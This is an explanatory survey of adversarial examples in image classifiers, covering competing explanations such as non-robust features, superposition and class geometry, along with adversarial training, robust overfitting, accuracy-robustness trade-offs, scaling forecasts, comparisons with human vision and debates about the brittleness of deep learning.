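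Suppose a faint texture raises some pixels by 1/255 in pictures of cats and lowers them by 1/255 in pictures of dogs. Added up over thousands of pixels, these changes could identify the animal very reliably. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 8/255 could easily reverse them. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor the shape of the ears over this texture.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They made a small adversarial change to each training image so that a standard network assigned it to a chosen target class, then labeled the altered image with that class. A dog that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on normal images with correct labels. The second data set in the table is a simplified version of ImageNet.

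| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal images from simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target class for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With the labels used in the last row, a network that learned the visible shapes would score close to zero. If every dog had the label "cat", for example, it would call normal dogs cats. The actual CIFAR-10 score was more than four times what guessing would give, so the networks must have learned something from the adversarial changes that also occurs in normal images.

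This gives another explanation of transfer, since different networks trained on similar data would learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered images with fixed target classes. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples.

Eric Wallace objected that the experiment was a case of distillation, in which one model learns from another. The first network had been trained on correct labels, and the altered images passed on some of what it had learned. As Buckner recounts, Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that only non-robust features could have carried that information. They also acknowledge work by Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new network cannot learn to classify normal images. Non-robust features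 are therefore not the only source of adversarial examples.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful these features are. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a trained network's internal response matched its response to a real photograph. Using a standard network produced noise-like "non-robust" images, while using an adversarially trained network produced recognisable "robust" ones. They then trained new networks on each kind of image in four ways. One method was ordinary training with labels, and the other three used no labels and trained networks to match altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise. They measured what these networks had learned by training a simple classifier on each network's output.

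On CIFAR-10, robust images gave at least 79% of the accuracy of ordinary images under every method, while non-robust images gave as little as 31%. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. But a network trained with labels had selected these features, and the other methods had no particular reason to use them. The result shows that the features are less general than visible shapes, but they could still carry information about the label.

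Ilyas and colleagues also reported that ordinary training on robust images produces a fairly robust network, which they took as evidence that adversarial vulnerability comes from the data. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack to test networks trained this way and found only limited robustness.

### Superposition

Another explanation is based on how networks represent concepts. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, called activations, and interpretability researchers often assume that a concept such as "fur" corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. (They also call these concepts features, but in this sense a feature is part of the network, not of the image.) A layer with 500 activations has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other. If it represents more features than that, which is called superposition, some directions must overlap, and activating one feature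 partly activates others. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, because only a few features are active at once.

An attacker can activate a target feature by slightly activating many features that overlap with it. If the target overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 others, raising each of those by 0.1 raises the target by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, as much as if the target feature were fully present. The small changes add up as they do in the linear model, but they are changes to features inside the network instead of pixel values.

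*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers four lines of evidence. The first is theoretical. Superposition would explain, for instance, why adversarial changes look like noise, since they activate many features that share only their overlap with the target. It would also explain how networks could learn from the apparently mislabelled images, because those images would contain mixtures of useful features.

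The second line of evidence comes from toy models that compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such models, varying how often each feature occurred. As features became rarer, superposition increased and the models generally became more vulnerable, but vulnerability fell temporarily when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

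The third line of evidence is that training the toy models on adversarial examples reduced superposition. Models without this training had about twice as much overlap on average.

The fourth line of evidence comes from ResNet18, an image classifier. Nobody can measure its superposition directly, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on versions of ResNet18 trained to resist stronger attacks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of one classifier, attacked images activated 351 autoencoder features on average, compared with 126 for unaltered images.

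The evidence is strongest in the toy models, where Gorton and Lewis could change superposition and observe the effect. In ResNet18 they could change only robustness, and activations that are simpler for reasons other than superposition might also be easier to reconstruct. They say they cannot determine how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested more specific predictions. They gave small linear networks inputs containing evidence for several classes, and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence. The networks had fewer hidden dimensions than classes, so their representations of the classes had to overlap. If the classes didn't overlap, the best attack would change only the evidence for the correct class and the target class.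 Because they do, it should also change the evidence for unrelated classes, in proportion to how much each overlaps with the correct and target classes.

The attacks PGD found closely matched this prediction. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This is not very surprising, because the gradient in a linear network already points almost exactly in the predicted direction. The transfer results are more informative. When the structure of the data led separately trained networks to arrange their classes more similarly, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98%. Attacks on larger image classifiers with a deliberately narrow layer also had the predicted structure. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but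 not necessary.

### The shape of a class

Salvatore and colleagues considered the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by adjusting random noise until the network was confident that it belonged to the class. They then measured how many dimensions the samples varied in, using the second version of effective rank from the work on benign overfitting.

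For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the result was about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. Natural images of a class vary in only about 10 dimensions by the same measure, and about 20 by another. The network's "cat" region therefore fills most of the space of possible images and includes vast numbers of images no person would call a cat. If the region extends almost everywhere, any picture of a dog is probably close to it.

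A simplified model makes this more precise. If the region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions, the expected squared distance from a random image to the region is roughly

(D − d)/6 + an extra term if the ellipsoid is small.

Each additional dimension therefore brings the region closer. In the CIFAR-10 version, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a region with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all of them. Real attacks need much smaller changes, since those within the 8/255 budget have a squared length of at most about 3. The model explains why the distance shrinks as dimensions are added, but not why it is so small in practice.

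Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. The class regions of networks with higher robust accuracy had fewer dimensions and were further from random starting images. Even the most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions. Most samples from the regions looked like noise, but a few from the lowest-dimensional regions of the most robust networks looked like a horse, a dog or a deer. On ImageNet, a standard network's regions had more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. So did the regions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, even when the text was gibberish.

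The correlation across 18 networks may come partly from the sampling method, so it does not establish that high dimension causes vulnerability. If a network is so vulnerable that tiny changes turn noise into a confident "cat", the samples will remain almost as varied as the noise they started from. The high dimension and the short distance would then both result from the vulnerability. The account also does not explain why training produces such large regions.

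Changing a network's geometry directly would be a better test. In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) trained each layer to bring images of the same class closer together relative to images of other classes. Their small networks kept more accuracy under attack than ordinary ones on handwritten digits and greyscale CIFAR-10 images. But their main tests used only random noise and weak one-step attacks.

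### Networks with random weights

Even untrained networks have adversarial examples. Because an untrained network hasn't learned to give correct answers, an adversarial example in this work is an input close to the original that reverses the sign of the network's output.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for several kinds of random convolutional network. In the simplest case, reversing the sign of every input value also reverses the sign of the output. Half of all rotations of an input therefore get a positive output and half a negative one. In a high-dimensional space, almost every point lies close to any region that fills half of the space, so almost every input has a neighbour with the opposite output.

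The guaranteed distance is fairly large in practice. For a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs, which the theorem also covers, there is at least a 95% chance of a sign change within about 20% of the input's length, measured by the L2 norm. Attacks on CIFAR-10 are usually limited to an L2 distance of about 2% of a typical image's length. The proof also does not show how to find the altered input.

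*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* proves a stronger result. With a probability of at least 95%, a single gradient step reverses the output's sign, and the step's length is typically the input's length divided by √d, up to a constant, where d is the number of input values. This is essentially the shortest distance possible. The proof makes the near-linearity argument rigorous by showing that the output is not very large, its slope is not very small, and the slope hardly changes nearby. Suppose the output is 0.5 and the slope is 1 at the input and never falls below two-thirds nearby. A step slightly longer than 0.75 then reverses the sign. By comparison, an input of 3,072 values close to 1 has a length of about 55.

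This theorem assumes smooth activation functions, a fixed number of layers, and layers that do not become much wider from one to the next. Image classifiers often violate the last condition, since many turn three colour channels into dozens in their first layer. Training also changes the weights, so neither theorem applies directly to a trained classifier, although Daniely cites separate proofs for trained networks with two layers. Still, adversarial examples can arise in random networks, which have not learned any patterns, so non-robust features cannot be the whole explanation.

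### How the explanations fit together

All four remaining explanations could apply to the same network. Training for accuracy could teach it faint but predictive patterns, many of which it could store in overlapping directions. Its nearly linear layers would then add up many small changes, and almost every image would lie close to the region it assigns to each class. Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as complementing the earlier accounts, and also use it to explain why networks trained on similar data share weaknesses.

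Researchers mainly disagree about which cause matters most. Ilyas and colleagues think it is the data, because any network trained only for accuracy will use whatever predicts the label. Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the primary cause. Salvatore and colleagues object to the data explanation because, if non-robust features were the only cause, robust networks would only ignore some patterns, but their class regions shrink as a whole. This objection isn't decisive, since ignoring patterns that can occur in almost any image might also shrink the regions. Measuring how much each cause contributes would require removing one from a full-sized network while leaving the others in place, and Gorton and Lewis know of no way to do this for superposition.

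These explanations all suggest that the weakness has a more fundamental cause than a lack of training data. They do not show that every possible deep network must have it, which is a separate question about the trade-offs and limits of robustness.

### Errors, artefacts or real patterns?

Even if Ilyas and colleagues are right that networks use predictive patterns that people cannot see, it is unclear whether relying on them is a mistake. Critics tended to treat the patterns as random noise, while defenders tended to treat them as real properties of the data. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner added a third possibility, that some of them are artefacts, which are systematic patterns created by the interaction between an instrument and the world.

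Artefacts, such as lens flares and the change in pitch of a train's horn as the train passes, can mislead people who do not know what causes them, but they can also carry information. The change in pitch is an example of the Doppler shift, which weather forecasters use to measure how fast something is approaching. Buckner's more technical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. Adding up smooth waves to approximate a signal that jumps suddenly produces an overshoot next to the jump. The overshoot correctly marks where the jump is but gives the wrong height, so it could help a doctor time a heartbeat but could cause serious mistakes in setting a pacemaker's voltage.

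The patterns might also be real but invisible to people. Many birds have four types of colour receptor and can see striking contrasts in plumage that looks dull to most humans. Buckner suggests that networks may do well at problems such as protein folding because they pick up complex patterns that people cannot grasp.

Predictive success alone does not show which patterns to trust. Buckner compares the problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before some time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined before t fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green", yet scientists would rely only on the second. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice kinds of pattern that tend to remain reliable. This argument does not support trusting non-robust features, because people do not notice them, but Quine also expected mature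 sciences to move beyond what seems natural to people.

Buckner recommends classifying the features and identifying which network designs and settings produce them. He also suggests analysing the same data with very different methods, because a pattern that appears with all of them is less likely to be an artefact of one. Evidence on whether non-robust features are artefacts is mixed. They often carry over between network designs, which suggests that they are not quirks of a single design. But Li and colleagues found that they were much less useful under other training methods, as one would expect if they were partly artefacts of training with labels.

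The answer affects how far to trust a network even when nobody is attacking it. The networks trained on apparently mislabelled images are strong evidence that at least some of the patterns are not noise, which would not help with new images and would lead a network that relied on it to make more ordinary mistakes. If the patterns are artefacts, the network's predictions may be sound while the conditions that produce them stay the same, but a new camera or a different way of processing images could make the patterns misleading, so anyone relying on the network needs to know where they come from. If the patterns are real properties of the objects, using them is no more a mistake than it is for a bird to use colours that people cannot see, and good test scores may reflect information that people miss.

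None of these explanations makes the network reliable for someone who needs the correct label even when an attacker can alter the image. If a small change to a picture of a panda can add a pattern that usually indicates a gibbon, the network may be responding correctly to that pattern, but "gibbon" is still the wrong label. Such errors show that the network is unreliable in the worst case. They are much weaker evidence that it has learned nothing real, because the same patterns can help it label ordinary pictures correctly.

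## Can the vulnerability be removed?

Nobody has removed the vulnerability to adversarial examples, even on images as small as those in CIFAR-10, but training has reduced it. Under the standard L-infinity budget, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network to 75% for the best model of 2024. Several theorems that seem to rule out a complete solution rely on assumptions that fit natural images poorly. Experiments suggest that the vulnerability persists because of too little data and inefficient training methods. Some of the remaining errors are on altered images that people also misclassify.

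### Training on the worst changes

Ordinary training searches for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, searches for weights that keep the loss small after the worst allowed change to each image:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and Δ for the set of allowed changes. The inner maximisation attacks the network, and the outer minimisation trains it. For each batch of images, the trainer uses PGD to search for changes that raise the current network's loss, then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on the altered images.

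It isn't obvious that this works, because adjusting the weights also changes which δ is the worst. For smooth functions, a classical result called Danskin's theorem shows that the weight adjustment that lowers the loss at the worst δ also lowers the maximum loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds the worst δ only approximately. In the experiments, the loss on altered images still fell steadily.

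The attack used in training has to be strong. When the allowed changes were large, networks trained on one-step changes became robust to those particular changes but had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although they could classify accurately after ordinary training. A simple boundary may separate the training images but still cut through the boxes of allowed changes around them. Keeping every box on the correct side takes a more complicated boundary.

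Adversarial training made a network that reads handwritten digits largely resistant to alterations within one size limit. It correctly classified 98.8% of unaltered digits, compared with 99.2% after ordinary training, and 89.3% of digits altered by the strongest attack tested. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, and attacks could still make the network misclassify more than half of the images.

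### The cost in computation and accuracy

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that running a ten-step attack on every batch makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. Robust networks also need more data. Training the paper's best model took 500 million samples, most of them images from generative models, whereas CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real training images.

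The loss of clean accuracy is harder to see, because papers on robust models seldom report what an ordinary model would have scored. *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, adds this comparison for 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The table shows the most robust model for each test. The last column gives the average loss of clean accuracy for all robust models whose exact design also has a published score after ordinary training. CIFAR-100 is a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

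| Test and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary model | Average loss, same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

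The comparison with the best ordinary model overstates how much adversarial training lowers a model's score, because the best ordinary model usually has a different design and may have been trained on much more data. The comparison in the last column is fairer, but it is not a controlled experiment either, because the scores for ordinary models come from other researchers' training runs.

Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that every error does equal harm and that an ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets 99.5% of normal images right but no attacked ones. The most robust model then makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues point out in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that a self-driving car will mostly meet regular street signs, so a designer might reasonably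 prefer the ordinary model. Andrew Ilyas, who led the work on non-robust features, told Communications of the ACM that the loss of accuracy isn't necessarily bad, because the lower figure may be more realistic if we expect networks to recognise images as people do.

New methods still lose some accuracy on clean inputs. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an addition to existing networks that raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under a combination of attacks by about 5 points. The addition also modestly lowered clean accuracy, which the paper calls a common trade-off.

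### Robust overfitting

An ordinary network can often fit its training data exactly without much harm to its predictions, and sometimes the overfitting is even benign. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that adversarial training is different. They tracked the robust test error, the share of test images that a network gets wrong under a PGD attack. On CIFAR-10 it reached its lowest point partway through training, just after the first cut in the size of the weight adjustments. It then rose by about 8 points, while the robust error on the training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting, and they found it on every data set they tried:

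| Data | L-infinity budget | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The same network did better earlier in training, so the further fitting harmed its predictions. Double descent does not undo this harm, because although wider networks had lower robust test error, training for longer raised that error at every width. Making a network larger and training it for longer both increase its capacity to fit the data, but here they had opposite effects.

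Rice and colleagues tried the usual remedies on a smaller network. Penalties on the weights, masking patches of the images and blending pairs of images gave final errors between 48.8% and 55.2%. Stopping training early, at a point chosen with 1,000 held-back images, gave 46.9%. Only combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier clearly improved on that, lowering the error to 40.2%.

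Early stopping also accounted for much of the progress that researchers had credited to new training methods. TRADES, a method that balances clean accuracy against the stability of predictions, had a reported robust error of 43.4%. The original 2017 method matched this when training was stopped at the right moment.

In tests by Yang and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network got every image wrong under attack, including the images it had been trained on. Overfitting can't explain that, because an overfitted model does well on its training data. After adversarial training, the network withstood attacks on about 93% of the training images but only 44% of the test images, so most of the remaining vulnerability was a failure to generalise.

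### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) constructs a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Suppose each input is a cat or a dog, with equal probability. One strong feature indicates the right animal 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features averages +0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs, with noise of standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is almost worthless, but the average of all 10,000 is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can make a cat's weak features look exactly like a dog's.

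An input whose strong feature indicates a cat while its weak features indicate a dog may be a dog with a misleading strong feature or a cat that someone has attacked. Without attacks, nearly all such inputs are dogs, so an accurate classifier has to answer "dog". About 5% of natural inputs contain a conflict of this kind. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong, so it can side with the strong feature at most a fifth of the time. An attack creates the same conflict in the other 95% of inputs, where the strong feature is correct. Robust accuracy is therefore at most about 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%.

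In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p, then

robust accuracy ≤ p / (1 − p) × (1 − clean accuracy).

A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% accuracy under attack. One that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack. More data would not help, because the conflict between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack comes from the distribution the data is drawn from.

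The theorem requires a strong feature that is sometimes wrong and a budget large enough to make one class look like the other. Yang and colleagues tested whether the usual budgets are that large. In CIFAR-10, the two most similar training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one colour value. The budget is 0.031, so an attacker could not make them identical even by altering both. The classes in the other three data sets they checked were also separated, apart from a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

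If classes are at least twice as far apart as an attacker can move an input, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust. An attacker can move a CIFAR-10 image at most 0.031 away from its own class, which leaves it at least 0.18 from every other class. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification. To show that networks can represent such a classifier, they built networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the data sets.

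This proves that such a classifier exists but doesn't show how to learn one. Constructing the classifier in the proof requires every possible image of each class, and a learner has only a sample. The separation is also a weak condition, because L-infinity distance is the largest difference between two images across their 3,072 values, and two unrelated photographs will nearly always differ a lot in at least one of them. Images outside the data set could lie closer together.

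Experiments support the view that much of the trade-off comes from current training methods. Yang and colleagues added dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, to TRADES. On images of house numbers, one version reached 94.1% clean accuracy and 62.4% under a PGD attack, compared with about 92% and 54% without dropout. Dropout could not have raised both figures if the network had already reached the limit of an unavoidable trade-off. Both kinds of accuracy have also improved on CIFAR-10, where the best model of 2024 beats the 2017 network by more than 6 points on clean accuracy and about 31 points on robust accuracy.

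Adversarial training can also raise accuracy on unaltered images instead of lowering it. Tsipras and colleagues found this when training examples were few, especially on handwritten digits, because the altered images served as extra data. As the training set grew, adversarial training began to lower accuracy.

### How much data and how large a network?

Even where an accurate and robust classifier exists, finding it may take more training examples than finding one that is only accurate. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple source of data, whatever the training algorithm or type of model. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), the number of examples needed in the paper's main case stays constant for ordinary learning as the number of input values, d, grows, but increases in proportion to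 √d for robust learning. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, but the theorem doesn't specify the constants, so robust learning would not necessarily need 55 times as many examples.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the reason. Two classes have opposite patterns of +1 and −1 across 3,072 values, and noise with a standard deviation of 3.7 hides the pattern in any one input. A learner with a single labelled example can use it as a template and classify nearly all new inputs correctly, because the template's errors cancel out over so many values. An attacker who may change each value by 0.5 can shift every value against the template, including its noise. These shifts add up instead of cancelling, and accuracy falls to about 2%. If the learner averages 14 examples, the noise in the template shrinks to about the size of the pattern, and nearly every attack of that strength fails.

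More data can meet this theorem's requirement. Natural images are not patterns with Gaussian noise, though, so nobody can use the theorem to calculate how many photographs are needed. Its qualitative prediction has still held up. Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap in experiments on popular image collections, and robust accuracy rose with the extra images in the overfitting experiments and with the later use of artificial images.

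Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that a network's size limits how smoothly it can fit noisy data. A model is smooth if small changes to its input cause only small changes to its output, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change. Suppose inputs are scaled so that a typical one has length 1. If a model with p parameters fits n examples, each with d input values, more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about √(nd/p). Memorising the labels smoothly therefore takes about nd parameters, although roughly n are enough to memorise them at all.

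For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, n times d is about 154 million. A network with 1.6 million parameters that fits noisy labels would have a constant of at least about 10, leaving aside the unknown factor in the theorem. This agrees with the finding that robust networks have to be large. But the theorem assumes inputs that vary in many dimensions, and natural images of one class vary in only about 10 to 20 by the measures that Salvatore and colleagues used. With d = 20, a million parameters would satisfy the bound. The theorem also doesn't apply to a network that doesn't fit the noise, which may be the case if it is trained on each image only once. Satisfying the bound doesn't guarantee robustness either, since attackers still fool networks with more than 154 million parameters.

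### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

In several 2018 papers, researchers including Justin Gilmer, Ali Shafahi and Saeed Mahloujifar argued that adversarial examples follow from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Their argument relies on concentration of measure, the fact that in many such spaces almost every point is close to any region that isn't extremely small.

Suppose inputs consist of 3,072 independent Gaussian values with variance 1, and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. At least half of all inputs then lie within a distance of 2.33 of a misclassified input, and at least 99% lie within 4.65, however the errors are arranged. These distances are small compared with the length of a typical input, which is about 55. Improving accuracy increases them only slowly. For half of the inputs to be more than 4.65 from any error, the error rate would have to drop from 1% to about two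 in a million.

The mathematics is sound and applies to every classifier, not just neural networks, but its relevance to photographs is doubtful. Natural images are not spread evenly over the space of possible images, and if classes form tight groups that are far apart, the theorem does not imply that most inputs have errors nearby. The theorem also covers only errors that have some probability of occurring among natural images. The altered images that fool classifiers almost never occur naturally, so a classifier's error rate on natural images is a poor guide to how close the altered images are to natural ones.

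Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues answered part of this objection in another 2018 paper by assuming that a smooth function generates the images from Gaussian noise. Small changes to the noise then lead to errors, but the corresponding changes to the image may be large enough to see. Yang and colleagues also cite two studies that calculated the lowest robust error any classifier could have on standard data sets, which was zero for the perturbation sizes usually tested. Those calculations use finite collections of images, so they can't exclude conflicts among images nobody has collected, but they show that the known theorems don't rule out a robust classifier on these benchmarks.

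### A forecast from scaling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether simply using more of everything would solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million artificial images of varying quality, and fitted formulas that, for images of perfect quality, take the form

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms vanish and E remains. Converted to accuracy under attack, the remaining loss puts a ceiling near 90% on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget.

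The formulas worked well within the range of the data. According to them, the previous record holder was too large for the computation used to train it. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computation on more images, scored about 1 point higher. The team's best model reached 73.71%.

On the longer forecast, reaching about 90% would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. This forecast assumes that training methods stay the same. It also extrapolates to hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the best model, so the ceiling is especially uncertain.

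Results since then are consistent with slow progress but hardly test the ceiling. The record in *VanillaBench* is only about 1.6 points higher. It comes from a network of the same design with an extra processing step after training, so the gain came from a change of method, not scale. The newest model on that leaderboard dates from 2024. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a broader comparison of image models, also found slow returns. Ten times as much data reduced the success of attacks by only about 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger reduced it by about 13.4%. However, its tests covered corrupted and masked images, which are easier to handle than worst-case changes.

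Results for text classifiers are more favourable. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computation it takes to train language models of different sizes to detect spam under attack, with the goal of cutting the attack's success rate to 10% while losing no more than 2 points of ordinary accuracy. The computation required grew as the model's size to the power of 0.6, more slowly than the computation used for the original training. It was about 0.3% of the original training computation for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. This is a modest goal against one attack, and models trained against a weaker attack did not reach it at any size. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that the computation needed for robustness must always grow faster than the computation needed to train the model.

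### Human vision as a test case

People recognise pandas in pictures that networks misclassify. If human vision is robust, robust vision is possible, and no theorem about classifiers in general can rule it out. But people are less robust than the usual examples suggest.

Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their own team the 2,629 adversarially altered test images that their best model got wrong. On average, the three classified only about 64% correctly, roughly 25 percentage points lower than for the unaltered versions. If they classified all the other test images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%.

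The team judged 727 of the altered images invalid because neither the human raters nor GPT-4 could reliably see the original class in them. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class. So for nearly 3% of the CIFAR-10 test set, a change within the standard budget can make people see a picture as a different class. Images that people would assign to different classes can therefore be closer together than the collected photographs suggest, which weakens the argument from the distance between classes. A perfect score on the benchmark would also require answers that people consider wrong. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

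The match between the human score and the predicted ceiling, both 90%, is less impressive than it looks because only three people took part, all from the research team, and the attack targeted only one network. Attacking a different network would have produced different images and a different human score.

Other experiments have found effects on people. As Bartoldson and colleagues recount, Gamaleldin Elsayed and co-authors showed in 2018 that images designed to fool ordinary networks could mislead people who had very little time to look. Guy Gaziv and colleagues found in 2023 that small changes to high-resolution photographs could mislead people without such a time limit, and more easily if the attack targeted a network already made robust. In the same year, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues asked people questions such as which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat, when neither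 showed a cat. People chose the picture altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255. This bias in a forced choice is a much weaker effect than mistaking a panda for a gibbon.

All these experiments may understate human vulnerability. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, so researchers design the changes for a network and then show them to people. Changes designed for one system can be much less effective against another. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, changes designed for an ordinarily trained copy lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, while changes designed for the network itself lowered it by more than 41. Human vision therefore shows that a system can resist the changes that fool today's networks, but not that a system can resist every change within the budget.

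Making networks more like people doesn't reliably make them robust either. Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 models and found only a weak overall correlation between robustness and average similarity to human vision. Salvatore and colleagues think robustness requires a particular kind of similarity, in which the images a network classifies as "cat" vary in about as few dimensions as real pictures of cats do. Even the most robust networks are still far from that.

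### A limit of deep learning, or of current methods?

The case for an inherent limit of deep learning is weak. The theorems about accuracy, data and concentration apply to any classifier, so they don't establish a limit specific to neural networks, and none of them rules out a robust network for natural images. Communications of the ACM reports that Oscar Deniz, a computer scientist at the University of Castilla-La Mancha, attributes the problem to current forms of machine learning rather than to the data. But other forms might avoid it, and the article presents his analysis as a reason to look for better designs.

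The evidence for a limit in current training methods is much stronger. Stopping training earlier, adding dropout and choosing a better balance between network size and data each raised robust accuracy. If a fundamental barrier had limited these networks, such ordinary changes should not have helped. The large gap in accuracy between training and test images under attack shows that data are a limit too. Computation is a limit mainly because current methods use it so inefficiently, and the forecast of 10³⁰ operations is a reason to look for better methods rather than larger computers.

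Even a method that reached the ceiling on CIFAR-10 would solve the problem for only one kind of change. Talluri reports that leading models' robustness to the worst of several kinds of change is 23.5 points lower than their average robustness across all of them. Adversarial training also needs Δ to be defined first, and nobody has a complete list of the changes an attacker could make to a road sign, a spam message or a spoken command.

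## Do these weaknesses limit what highly capable systems can do?

A system is brittle if small or unfamiliar changes to its input make it fail. Brittleness limits what anyone can guarantee about a neural network, but it has been a poor predictor of what networks can achieve. In 2017 and 2018, two prominent critics argued that brittle models must be matching patterns in their training data, and one of them predicted that such models would remain unable to reason. In 2026, systems built on deep learning proved the Riemann hypothesis and refuted a central assumption of theoretical computer science. Yet leading models still give inconsistent answers to easy questions, and Go programs stronger than any human have lost to strategies that an amateur could beat.

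### The argument from brittleness

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software library Keras, made the argument in a May 2017 blog post, *The limitations of deep learning*. He described a network as a chain of smooth geometric transformations that map one space of points, such as images, onto another, such as labels. Training can determine such a map only where examples are plentiful. He took the case of the panda that a network labelled "gibbon" as evidence that these maps are brittle and very different from human perception.

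Chollet concluded that networks can achieve only "local generalisation", which means coping with new inputs very close to their training data. People can also handle situations unlike any they have met, because they reason with abstract models of the world. He wrote that a network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn how to land a rocket on the moon, while engineers who know physics need only one or a few.

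The psychologist Gary Marcus reached a similar conclusion in *Deep Learning* (2018), which lists ten limits of the technique. He argued that several of them, including how easily networks are fooled, arise because networks can fill in answers between known examples but cannot go beyond the region those examples cover.

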